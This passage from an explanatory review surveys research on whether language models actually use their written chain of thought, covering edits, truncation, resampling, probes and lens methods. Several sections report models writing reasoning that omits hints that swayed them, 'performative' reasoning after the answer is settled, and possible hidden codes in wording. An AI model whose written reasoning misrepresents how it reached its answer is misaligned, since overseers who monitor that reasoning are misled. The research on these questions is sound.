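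The remaining 10.5 points are the most that content could add beyond what filler already provides. They don't measure how much the model relies on content when it writes out its working, because it may still use the written numbers on problems it could also solve with filler. Brauer and colleagues found signs that the model computes differently in the two cases. When DeepSeek V3 solved the equations with dots, the intermediate values were spread across the filler positions, but when it wrote out its working, each value appeared in the hidden states just before the model wrote it. The researchers caution that this is a visual comparison on one task.

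If filler doesn't help, that doesn't prove that written steps help only through their content, because models have had little practice with filler and it can confuse them, as it did Qwen3.5-397B. Results also depend on the kind of filler, so a researcher who tries 17 kinds and reports the best will overstate the gain unless they measure it again on new questions. If a problem needs more dependent steps than the model has layers for, no amount of filler can replace the written results.

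## Does the answer depend on what the written steps say?

If a model does better with written reasoning than with the same amount of filler, the content of the reasoning probably helped. But the improvement is an average over many questions, so it doesn't show that the "86" in a particular chain of thought helped produce "radon". *Bypassing the Rationale*, a paper on models that reach answers by hidden routes, makes the same point about any gain from written reasoning. Researchers therefore edit the reasoning text and check whether the answer changes.

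### Two paths from question to answer

Let $x$ be the question, $c$ the reasoning text and $y$ the answer. The question can influence the answer along two paths:

$$x \to c \to y \qquad \text{and} \qquad x \to y$$

On the path through $c$, the model writes "86" and later forward passes use it to find the element. On the direct path, later passes attend to the question and the hidden states formed there, and reach radon without using the written number. Both paths can operate in the same run, and causal mediation analysis measures how much influence travels along each. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) draws diagrams of this kind with three variables for ordinary language models and four for reasoning models.

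Chains of thought that contain "86" tend to end in "radon", but this would be true even if the model ignored its own text, because the question leads to both. To separate the paths, researchers keep the question fixed and compare

$$P(y \mid x, c) \quad \text{with} \quad P(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(c'))$$

where $c'$ is an edited text. The "do" means that the experimenter puts $c'$ in place instead of waiting for the model to write it. Since the tokens determine everything that later passes have to work with, the model keeps no other record of its original text, provided that the experimenter also clears the key-value cache.

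Suppose the edit lowers the probability of "radon" from 0.95 to 0.40 and raises the probability of "gold" from 0.01 to 0.55. The text then has a large effect, but something else still makes "radon" likely. An experimenter can test the direct path by keeping "86" in the text and changing the question to one about a person who died at 79. If the answer becomes "gold", the question has overridden the text.

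### Changing 86 to 79

If we change the written "86" to "79" and the model answers "gold", it must have used the edited number. But in the original run, the written number and the model's own knowledge both pointed to radon. The model may have already settled on radon before it wrote anything, and changed its answer only because the edited text contradicted it. The edit therefore shows that the text can control the answer, but not that the original answer came from the text. *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* compares this to a student who already knows the answer but writes out the derivation anyway and hands in whatever result it gives.

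An answer of "Radon" is harder to interpret. The model may have ignored the text, or it may have looked up Tesla's age again from the question. If the text also gives his dates of birth and death, the model may have calculated 86 from those, which would still be using the unedited part of the text. It might also have used the written number in the original run and stopped using it here only because 79 is wrong. The edit creates a situation that rarely arises in normal use, because a model that can recall Tesla's age would almost never write "79" there.

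The result also depends on what happens after the edit. Requiring an immediate answer tests whether the next few forward passes use the edited number. If the experimenter lets the model keep writing, it can add "Wait, Tesla died at 86" and then use the corrected text to reach radon as usual.

### Editing a sum

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Schrödinger’s CoT*. GPT-OSS-20B had to add two three-digit numbers, a task it may be able to do without writing out steps. To add 111 and 435, it typically writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The team produced 256 chains in this format, changed one number in a step and looked at the number the model gave next. For example, if "511 + 30" becomes "611 + 30", a model that uses the text should continue with 641. Averaged across the steps, the model followed the edit 39.3% of the time.

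Even when the model only had to copy the finished total, it followed the edit about half the time. Kang and colleagues conclude that in the other half it had already determined the answer independently of the chain. This doesn't follow, because the model could have redone the last addition from the numbers still in the text. The same problem affects the earlier steps. In their example, the correct 511 appears immediately before the altered 611.

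When Kang and colleagues let the model continue writing after an edit, its final answer was usually right. They sorted the continuations into four types, first by hand for a sample of 60 and then with a language model for all 3,072.

| What the model did after the edit | By hand | By language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the error and corrected it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Carried the error through to a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
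| Added a step that made the error fit the right answer | 10.0% | 15.7% |
| Reasoned with the error, then gave the right answer anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

In one chain for 252 + 175, an edit replaced 100 with 500, and the model compensated by writing "252 + 500 − 325", which equals the correct answer, 427. It probably chose 325 by using either an answer it already had or the original problem. Cases where the model corrects the error are more ambiguous, because a model that writes "Wait" may have checked the addition or may have detected that the number didn't lead to an answer it already had.

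Kang and colleagues also found that the edit changed how the model processed the text. For one of the additions, the model followed the edited number only 21.1% of the time. The team then forced it to use the attention pattern from unedited runs on other sums, so that it drew on each position as much as it normally would, and the figure rose to 73.3%. When they used attention patterns from edited runs instead, the figure was 14.7%, so the forcing alone didn't cause the rise. The model apparently uses the written number normally but relies on it less when it looks wrong. If so, simple edits understate how much a model normally depends on its text, at least on easy sums where it has another way to get the answer.

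### Cutting the reasoning short

Removing text avoids the need to invent a wrong step. The experimenter cuts the chain of thought at some point and asks for the answer immediately. *LIFT* (2025), a paper on training models to rely on their written steps, expresses the effect of removing step $i$ and everything after it as

$$s_i^{\mathrm{trunc}} = \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_n) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

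where $q$ is the question, $a$ the answer and $r_1, \ldots, r_n$ the steps. If "radon" has probability 0.9 after the full text and 0.3 when the text stops just before "86", the score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. A score near zero means that the earlier steps had already made the answer about as likely as it would get.

This test comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a 2023 paper in which Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model with 175 billion parameters. For each question on eight multiple-choice tests, they collected 100 chains of thought, mostly three to six sentences long, and cut them off after each sentence. In another version, a different model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there. The scores below summarise how often the answer changed across all the cuts or edits, with zero meaning that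 it never changed.

| Test | Gain from written reasoning (points) | Cutting the text | Adding a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | +15.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | +1.0 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (57 exam subjects) | +3.8 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | −4.7 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | +4.4 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | +2.7 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
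| ARC-Challenge (school science) | +2.3 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | +0.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The written reasoning changed the final answer in more than 60% of cases on AQuA, but in less than 10% on the last three tests. How much the answer depended on the reasoning was only weakly related to how much the reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but barely changed the score, presumably because it made nearly as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

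Lanham and colleagues treat an answer that stays the same after the reasoning is cut as a sign that the reasoning was post-hoc, written after the model had chosen its answer. But this test, like Liu and colleagues' Necessity score, shows only that the model can reach the same answer without the missing text. The model may still use that text when it is present. High accuracy also limits how much the answers can change. The model got about 96% of ARC-Easy questions right both with and without reasoning, so the two sets of answers could differ on at most about 8% of questions, however the model arrived at them.

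This affects their best-known finding, that larger models write less faithful reasoning. They compared the answers that models of different sizes gave with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight tests, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer more often than the 175-billion-parameter one. On sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty, answers changed less often with larger models and easier sums. These results are good evidence that larger models need the text less on a given task, but they don't show that larger models use it less. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra would look almost independent of its written reasoning on school maths problems, because it can solve nearly all of them without writing out steps.

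### Adding mistakes and swapping the text

Adding a mistake to the written steps tests more directly whether the model uses them. One AQuA question states that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those own at least four, so the correct answer is 7.2% of the population. Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% in the written reasoning to 20%, and the model used the changed figure to get 6%, even though the 24% was still in the question. The answer options didn't include 6%, and the model chose 4.67%, although the correct 7.2% was slightly closer.

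On all eight tests, adding a mistake changed the answers more than cutting the text did. We would expect this if the model can often answer without the text but uses it when it is there. Some of the difference may be due to chance, though, because the model wrote a new continuation after each mistake, and newly sampled reasoning can reach a different answer even without a mistake. Having the model also continue from the original sentence would show how much the answers vary by chance.

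The format of the written steps also affects how much the answer depends on them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) applied similar tests to reasoning that breaks a question into smaller ones. Mistakes changed the model's answer much more often in that format than in an ordinary chain of thought.

Experimenters can also replace the whole text. Boman proposes comparing the model's direct answer with its answers after each of four texts: its own reasoning, a correct text from elsewhere, a minimally corrupted text, and an irrelevant text of the same length. The irrelevant text controls for length, and the corrupted text shows whether one detail matters. If the correct text helps more than the model's own, the model can use good reasoning that it failed to write.

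*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) describes such a substitution in a model that writes out reasoning about its visual input before deciding how to move. Replacing this reasoning with a fixed text cut the model's score for navigation decisions from 72.14% to 11.84%. A plausible but wrong version of the reasoning had a similar effect. The paper concludes that the text drives the decisions and that the model doesn't use its visual input to override the text. But the average error in its planned path rose only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres, so most of the information about the path must have reached the output by another route.

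### When the last line gives the answer

A model's answer may depend only on the conclusion of the written text, and not on the steps before it. Suppose the text reads "Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. The answer is gold." If the model answers "gold", its answer depends on the text but not on the steps, which lead to radon.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a final line stating the answer can distort tests that insert mistakes into the written steps. When Garcia corrupted the last third of worked solutions to GSM8K maths problems, including the answer line, the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed only that line, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by four points, so the larger drop isn't evidence that the important steps come at the end. In another set of problems, whose solutions introduced the key quantities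 early and never restated the answer at the end, corrupting the first third was what lowered accuracy.

Garcia then kept all the correct steps and added a wrong answer at the end. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63 to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion, did so in 30%, and Qwen 2.5-32B in about 1%. Small models evidently tend to copy a stated answer, and this may be a much less serious problem for large ones. Most of the GSM8K solutions came from the benchmark rather than from the models tested, so the experiment shows how a model reads a finished solution, which may differ from how it uses one it is writing.

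Garcia recommends that researchers test the model with only the question, record where the text gives the answer, and corrupt each part of the text in turn. Without the question-only test, a model that never needed the text will look robust to any corruption of it. In earlier tests of paraphrases, Lanham and colleagues reworded only the beginning of each text because the last sentences usually gave the answer.

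The same issue could affect the opposite finding, that late steps matter little. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Loffgren and colleagues corrupt individual steps and measure how much the model's confidence in its answer drops. On GSM8K, steps after the fifth of six add almost nothing, and on a task with nested brackets the same is true after about 80% of the chain. They suggest that the early and middle steps have most of the influence. To know whether this is true of the computation, we would need to know where each chain first gives its answer.

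### Models that notice the edit

Current reasoning models write much longer chains of thought than the model Lanham and colleagues studied, and have more room to recover from changes to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models on 600 competition maths problems that all nine could solve, and on smaller sets of science and logic problems. They stopped each model's reasoning at five points between 10% and 90% of its length, made one of seven edits, and let the same model continue eight times. They counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight continuations gave the right answer.

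Most of the edits changed only the latest step. Some were harmless (e.g. a correct step from another model), some were noise (e.g. a paragraph from Wikipedia), and others were misleading (e.g. a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact or the start of reasoning on an unrelated topic). Most models recovered almost every time. Edits near the start did more harm than later ones, and the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even when given up to five wrong steps separated by some reasoning.

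The recovery shows that no single step was irreplaceable, but it doesn't show that the reasoning text as a whole was unnecessary, because the models recovered by writing more of it. After an invented fact about multiplying by nine, one model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the conditions of the problem. All the earlier steps were still there for it to use. Across all models, expressions of doubt became more common immediately after an edit and returned to normal within about five sentences.

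The doubts themselves seem to affect the answer. On the logic problems, adding the word "Wait" after the edit raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the edit was an unrelated opening placed early in the text. For most other edits, it helped by a few points or less.

Models also write more when they recover from an edit. A Wikipedia paragraph made the reasoning 53 to 167% longer in seven of the nine models, while a wrong step made it 9 to 32% longer in eight of them. So an edit can change the computation substantially without changing the answer. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote more than four times as much after every kind of edit, even a correct step, which suggests that the interruption affected it more than the edit's content did.

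Von Recum and colleagues also let one model continue another's edited reasoning, to test whether recovery depended on the text or on the model continuing it. The smallest of the three models in this test recovered on about 65% of problems when it continued its own text and 67% when it continued text from QwQ-32B, the strongest. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% even when it continued the smallest model's text. Recovery therefore depended far more on the continuing model's ability to repair errors than on the quality of the earlier reasoning.

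### Changing the words and keeping the meaning

If a model uses its written steps for their ordinary meaning, paraphrasing them should not change the answer. If it hides information in its choice of words, rewording would destroy that information and accuracy should fall. Lanham and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the start of each chain of thought without seeing the question, and accuracy stayed almost the same on nearly all the tests.

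Von Recum and colleagues got a different result. Of their seven edits to the reasoning, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently, although a manual check of 100 paraphrases confirmed that they preserved the content. When only the first tenth of the reasoning was paraphrased, four of five models then wrote about 60% less than before. The paraphrases had removed most of the expressions of doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style, checked less and stopped earlier. Wording can therefore matter even if it carries no information about the problem, in a hidden code or otherwise, because it affects how the model goes on reasoning.

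A paraphrase can also miss a code. If a model wrote "96" and read it back as 86, a paraphraser would reword the text around the number but leave the number unchanged.

### Letting the model write the replacement

Edits that the model would never write can be avoided by having it write the replacement. The experimenter keeps the text up to a given sentence, deletes the rest and lets the model continue many times. *Thought Branches* (2025) defines the importance of sentence $S_i$ as

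$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A_{S_i})\,\bigr]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the answer when the original sentence is present, $A'_{S_i}$ is the answer after resampling, and $T_i$ is the new sentence. The calculation uses only continuations whose new sentence differs enough in meaning from the original. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and is zero when they are identical. If the model answers "radon" 90% of the time and "gold" 10% with the original sentence, but 50% each after resampling, the importance is $0.5\ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51.

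*Thought Anchors* (2025) used resampling to compare how much different kinds of sentence influence the answer in two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty had more influence than sentences that calculated something or recalled a fact. The paper concludes that high-level organisation structures reasoning more than low-level calculation does.

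This ranking helps find the places where the reasoning could have gone another way, but it doesn't show that calculations take place outside the text. Suppose a model writes "I need Tesla's age at death" and then "He died at 86". If we delete the second sentence, the plan is still there, and the model will almost certainly write 86 again in some form. The sentence therefore gets a low score, even if the model can't reach the answer without it. Requiring the replacement to have a different meaning may not solve this. *Thought Branches* measures similarity by comparing numerical representations of the sentences, and those of "He died at 79" and "He died at 86" are probably very similar, so the method may discard the replacement we want to study.

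*Thought Branches* partly addresses the problem by tracking whether deleted content returns later. It defines an idea's resilience as the number of interventions needed to keep it out of the text. It also defines a stricter measure of importance that uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears. In the example of Tesla's age, these would be the rare runs in which the model never writes 86. They would be better evidence of whether the model needs the number, but they may also be unusual in other ways.

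Resampling every sentence also takes a lot of computation. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less. It estimates how much each part of one given text raises the probability of the parts that follow, and the number of forward passes grows only in proportion to the number of parts. The method could show, for instance, that "86" makes "element 86 is radon" more likely, even if removing either one would not change the final answer.

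### Text that the model uses but that leaves something out

Several of these papers call their measures "faithfulness". Reasoning is faithful if it accurately describes what led to the answer, but an edit tests only dependence, which is whether changing the text changes the answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge this difference and note that they had no independent way to observe the model's real reasoning.

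*Reasoning for No Reason*, a news summary, describes an experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, such as a remark about what a Stanford professor thought. The hints influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning often didn't mention them.

Suppose someone adds to the Tesla question that a professor believes the answer is gold, and the model writes "Tesla died at 79, and element 79 is gold" and answers "gold". If we change the text to "Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon", the model answers "radon". The answer depends on the text, but the text leaves out why the model wrote 79. In the causal diagram, the hint is part of $x$ and influences $y$ through $c$ without appearing in $c$. Editing the reasoning alone would not reveal the hint's influence. To detect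 it, we would have to delete the professor's remark from the question and see whether the model still wrote 79.

We could also delete the hint but keep the written reasoning it influenced. If the model still answered "gold", that reasoning would be enough to produce the hint's effect. If it answered "radon", the hint must also have affected the answer directly.

Written steps can also describe a model's computation accurately without affecting its answer. A model may work out in its hidden states that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon, and only then write those steps down. Changing the written number might not change the answer, because the model already has it. To confirm this, researchers would need to read the answer from the hidden states before the model writes the number, or edit those states and see whether the answer changes accordingly.

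## At what point in the reasoning is the answer settled?

A model that writes "Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon" may have worked out radon before writing either step. Researchers test for this by tracking the model's answer through the reasoning text to find where it stops changing.

### Two ways to track an answer

In forced answering, the experimenter cuts off the text after each step, as Lanham and colleagues did, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Plotting the probability of the model's answer against the number of steps kept gives a curve.

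Alternatively, the experimenter can train a probe on hidden states from many chains of thought to predict the model's final answer. The probe can then estimate the probability of each possible answer at any point in a new chain of thought, without interrupting the model.

These methods measure slightly different things. Forcing an answer gives the model a few more forward passes, in which it can finish the remaining steps. If the text stops after "Tesla died at 86", the model can still look up element 86 while it processes the added phrase. A correct forced answer therefore shows that the model could finish from that point, but it may not have reached the answer by then. A probe uses only hidden states from before that point, but it may find information that the model never uses.

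The curve should depend on how the model reaches its answer. These invented figures show the probability of the eventual answer in three cases:

| Share of the text written | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gradual derivation | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Sudden commitment | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

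A gradual rise in the curve might come from ruling out the options one by one, and a sudden jump from a calculation whose early results don't make any answer more likely than the others. Averaging over texts can hide this difference. If ten texts each have a sudden jump, but at ten different points, their average rises gradually, so telling the two apart requires curves for individual texts.

### Sudden commitment

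Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on two sets of competition mathematics problems (MATH-500 and AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA's science questions. They measured the importance of sentence $i$ by how much it raised the model's confidence, and called the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary, $i^*$:

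$$\Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_i \Delta_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of the forced answer's first token after $i$ sentences. If confidence starts at 0.05 and goes to 0.08, 0.90 and 0.93 over three sentences, the boundary is the second sentence, where confidence rises by 0.82.

For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the largest rise in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so a single sentence usually accounted for most of the increase. The boundary's average position depended more on the model than on the task. Gemma reached it after 13–23% of the text and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%. After the boundary, confidence always stayed above the midpoint between its value with no reasoning and its value with the full text. Scalena and colleagues call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it.

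After the boundary, the models often wrote as if they were still deciding, starting sentences with words such as "wait" and "but" about as often as before it. Most real changes of answer came before the boundary. In many of its texts on MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b made at least one confident guess that it later dropped, and these texts were more than twice as long as the others.

These results don't cover recalled answers, because the team excluded texts where the model was right without reasoning or where reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5.

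The curve can jump suddenly even when the model spread its work over many sentences. Suppose a model is tracking five boxes through a list of swaps and writes the arrangement after each one. If we force an answer early, the model has to work through all the remaining swaps internally, and it fails. Once few enough swaps remain, it succeeds and the curve jumps, but every arrangement it wrote before then may have been necessary. The curve can also jump at a sentence that states the answer, which the model then copies.

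To check the boundary, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on AIME problems by between 1 and 5. The model kept its answer in 95% of cases when they changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, but in only 61% when they cut the text at the boundary and changed 20% of the numbers before it. This comparison is uneven because the model had all the earlier text intact in the first case and no later text in which to recover in the second. When they changed half of the later numbers, 28% of the answers changed, so the later text can still affect the answer even if the model doesn't need it.

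### Early confidence on recall questions

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS-120B on multiple-choice questions from GPQA and a corrected version of MMLU, including some that models can answer from memory. It compared forced answers and probes with a monitor, another language model that read the text so far and identified which answer, if any, the text was leaning towards.

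The probes pooled hidden states from the whole text up to a given point, giving more weight to positions that helped predict the answer. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes and forced answers often gave the model's eventual answer from the start, long before the monitor could. On GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The monitor's accuracy rose much faster than the probe's on MMLU because the probe had little left to gain. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes of the two accuracy curves differed by 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, whose slopes differed by 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA.

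Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when a model knows its answer but writes as if it doesn't. Some gap between what the model knows and what its text shows is unavoidable, since a monitor can't find an answer the model hasn't written yet. The text the model goes on to write is more telling. Asked what the term "New World Order" meant, DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe's confidence in the answer had been over 90% since the end of the question and never changed.

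Smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 settled on their answers later when given the same MMLU questions. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, probe accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the text. The same question may require reasoning from one model and only recall from another.

Differences in method may explain why the two papers seem to disagree about whether commitment is gradual and whether it depends on the difficulty of the question. Boppana and colleagues' gradual curves are averages over many questions, so they are compatible with a sudden jump in each text. Scalena and colleagues removed the questions that models could answer without reasoning, the same questions on which Boppana's team found the earliest confidence. Removing them would make difficulty look less important.

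### Savings from stopping early

If the later text isn't needed, a developer could save computation by stopping the model once a probe detects that it has committed to an answer. Boppana and colleagues stopped the model when their probe was confident enough, and used the probe's prediction as the answer. For DeepSeek-R1, the threshold was 95% confidence. The figures in the first four rows below come from *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, the company where most of them work. Scalena and colleagues trained a probe to recognise when a model had reached its final answer, then stopped the text and had the model answer. The last two rows show their results from stopping at the first such signal and after five in a row.

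| Model | Test | Reasoning tokens saved | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU | 67.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 33.4% | 100.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 61.3% | 94.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 26.1% | 98.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, first signal | MATH-500 | 39% | 89% |
| gpt-oss-20b, five signals | MATH-500 | 26% | 98% |

Scalena and colleagues report that stopping early saves up to 55% of the tokens "with negligible impact on model performance", but this is a best case. Gemma saved 55% on MATH-500, where the probe missed the boundary in a quarter of the texts and fired too early in 16%. On the logic puzzles, stopping early cut gpt-oss-20b's accuracy from 97% to 86% and saved only 6% of the tokens.

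The probe still did better than cutting every text at the same percentage of its length, so it does detect something about individual texts. But keeping most of the accuracy after any cut shows only that the text removed was usually unnecessary.

### What a successful probe may be detecting

A powerful probe might work out the answer itself from information that the model hasn't yet combined. This is a serious possibility in Boppana and colleagues' study, where a pooling probe averaged 88% accuracy on MMLU with DeepSeek-R1, while a simple probe that saw one position at a time scored only 32%, barely above chance. They tried to rule it out by training the same kind of pooling probe on random answers, and it scored 28%. But random answers contain no pattern that could carry over to new questions, so even a probe that could solve the questions would score near chance.

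A better control is to train the same probe on lower layers, which have done less processing. If it does just as well there, the probe is probably working out much of the answer itself. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe could read the answer only from about layer 20, which suggests that it relied on the model's computation. For GPT-OSS, the probe also had some success on the first few layers, so there is more reason to doubt that it did. Forced answers are another check because they don't need a trained probe, and on MMLU they too were often right early in the reasoning.

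A probe meant to detect the final answer can also pick up the next word instead. Just before a model writes "It can't be gold", its hidden states must contain something about gold. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the final answer and another, on the same hidden states, to predict the candidate that the model was about to mention. They tested both on artificial puzzles with several candidates, just before the model named a wrong one. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-mention probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%, close to its chance level of 18.6%. The final-answer probe became accurate only shortly before the model wrote the answer, rising from chance 16 tokens before to 39.3% four tokens before and 85.7% one token before.

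This doesn't undermine every early reading. When Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU in reasoning mode, the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. The cause of the reversal is unknown because the model, task and type of probe differed from those in the puzzle experiment. Researchers using another model or task would have to run the two-probe comparison on it themselves.

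A model may compute an answer without using it in what it does next. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can change the hidden states along the direction that the probe uses and see whether the answer changes too. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) did this with two reasoning models deciding whether to call a software tool. A probe could predict the decision very well before the models wrote any reasoning. Pushing the hidden states towards the opposite decision changed it in 11 to 79% of cases at the strongest settings, while pushing them in an unrelated direction never did. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally explained that it couldn't play the song. After the intervention, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

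This is good evidence that the direction affects the decision, but not that the decision was final before the reasoning began. Esakkiraja and colleagues kept pushing while the model wrote, so the pushing may have influenced the reasoning or the final choice directly. The yes-or-no experiments in *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* have the same limitation, and the paper suggests ending the push before the model states its answer. In that paper, pushing often changed the answers of ordinary instruction-following models, but had little success with the one reasoning model tested.

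### When later text changes the answer

A model can favour one answer early in its reasoning and still end with another. In one example from *Reasoning Theater*, DeepSeek-R1 had to choose what a line of Python 3 code prints. After considering each option, it favoured an answer based on Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer reached 90%. At step 38, the model identified the difference between the two versions and switched to another option, so stopping it at 90% confidence would have produced the wrong answer.

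Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found a curve that fits none of the three expected shapes. Dalton tested versions of Olmo-3-7B from different stages of training on addition problems. In one experiment with 100 problems, two versions got 98% and 99% right without any written reasoning. When Dalton forced them to answer two-thirds of the way through a written solution, they got only 17–22% right, but with the complete solution they got 89–96% right. The unfinished working probably led the models to give a partial result or continue the wrong calculation, since they are unlikely to have lost the ability to add and then regained it. A wrong answer forced partway through the reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't have the right one.

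The early answers weren't settled either, because faulty reasoning could overturn them. Both versions of the model could add the numbers correctly without written reasoning, but on ten of the problems one version had written faulty reasoning. Given that reasoning again, it repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the other version gave the wrong answer seven times. To avoid counting an answer that later text overturns, Dalton dates commitment from the point after which every forced answer is correct. In a larger set of tests, at most 18.8% of the texts in any group had reached that point by halfway.

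*Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* reports similar results on questions about whether a statement contained an anachronism. Probes could predict the model's answer almost perfectly before it wrote any reasoning, and removing the reasoning seldom changed the answer. But substituting reasoning that led to the opposite answer changed the model's answer more than half the time in every model tested.

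Later steps may check an answer even if they usually confirm it. An experimenter could test this by having the model continue many times from the point where it seems to have settled on an answer, and counting how often it ends with a different one. The test should include cases where the early answer is wrong, since a check has nothing to correct when the answer is right.

### Which text can have produced the answer

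If a model can already give its answer partway through its reasoning, the text after that point can't have made this possible. In Scalena and colleagues' experiments, 77–87% of Gemma's text and 32–57% of gpt-oss-20b's came after that point. That later text may still confirm or overturn the answer.

The text written before the answer is settled may have produced the answer, but the order alone doesn't prove that. The text may have helped only by providing extra token positions for computation, as filler does, or the model may have been computing the answer internally while it wrote something irrelevant. Tests that replace the text with filler or edit it can help distinguish these possibilities.

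Suppose forced answers to the Tesla question are wrong until the model writes "Tesla died at 86", and are then always radon. The written 86 may have been an offloaded step. The next sentence, "element 86 is radon", wasn't needed, because the model could do that lookup internally. But in the uninterrupted run, the model may have copied "radon" from that sentence. We would have to change the sentence to find out.

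## In which layers and at which tokens does a given step happen?

Forced answers and probes can show roughly which sentence settles an answer. Locating a single step, such as finding Tesla's age at death, requires more precision because a model has a separate hidden state at every layer and token position. For a 20-token question, a 60-layer model has 1,200 hidden states where the number 86 could first appear.

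### Reading a hidden state as words

To choose its next token, a model multiplies the final layer's hidden state by a fixed matrix, $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the hidden state $h_\ell$ at an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)\bigr)$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual normalisation and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. If, at the end of the Tesla question, "86" ranked first in the middle layers and "radon" ranked first in later layers, that would be an initial sign that the model had done both lookups internally.

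The logit lens assumes that every layer represents concepts in the same way, which isn't true of the lower layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a question with Mars as the intermediate step and the colour red as the answer. "Mars" and "red" appeared in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth the lens produced only meaningless fragments. The tuned lens, which trains a correction for each layer to match the model's eventual output, showed the predicted next token from early layers onward but missed the intermediate results. It is a poor tool for finding intermediate steps because it is trained to predict the final output at every layer.

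Gurnee and colleagues propose a third version, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. For each layer they calculate

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The fraction measures how much a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ changes the final layer's hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$. The average covers many positions and 1,000 prompts. The lens multiplies $h_\ell$ by $J_\ell$ before applying $W_U$, so it lists the words that a hidden state tends to make the model write, whether next or later in the text.

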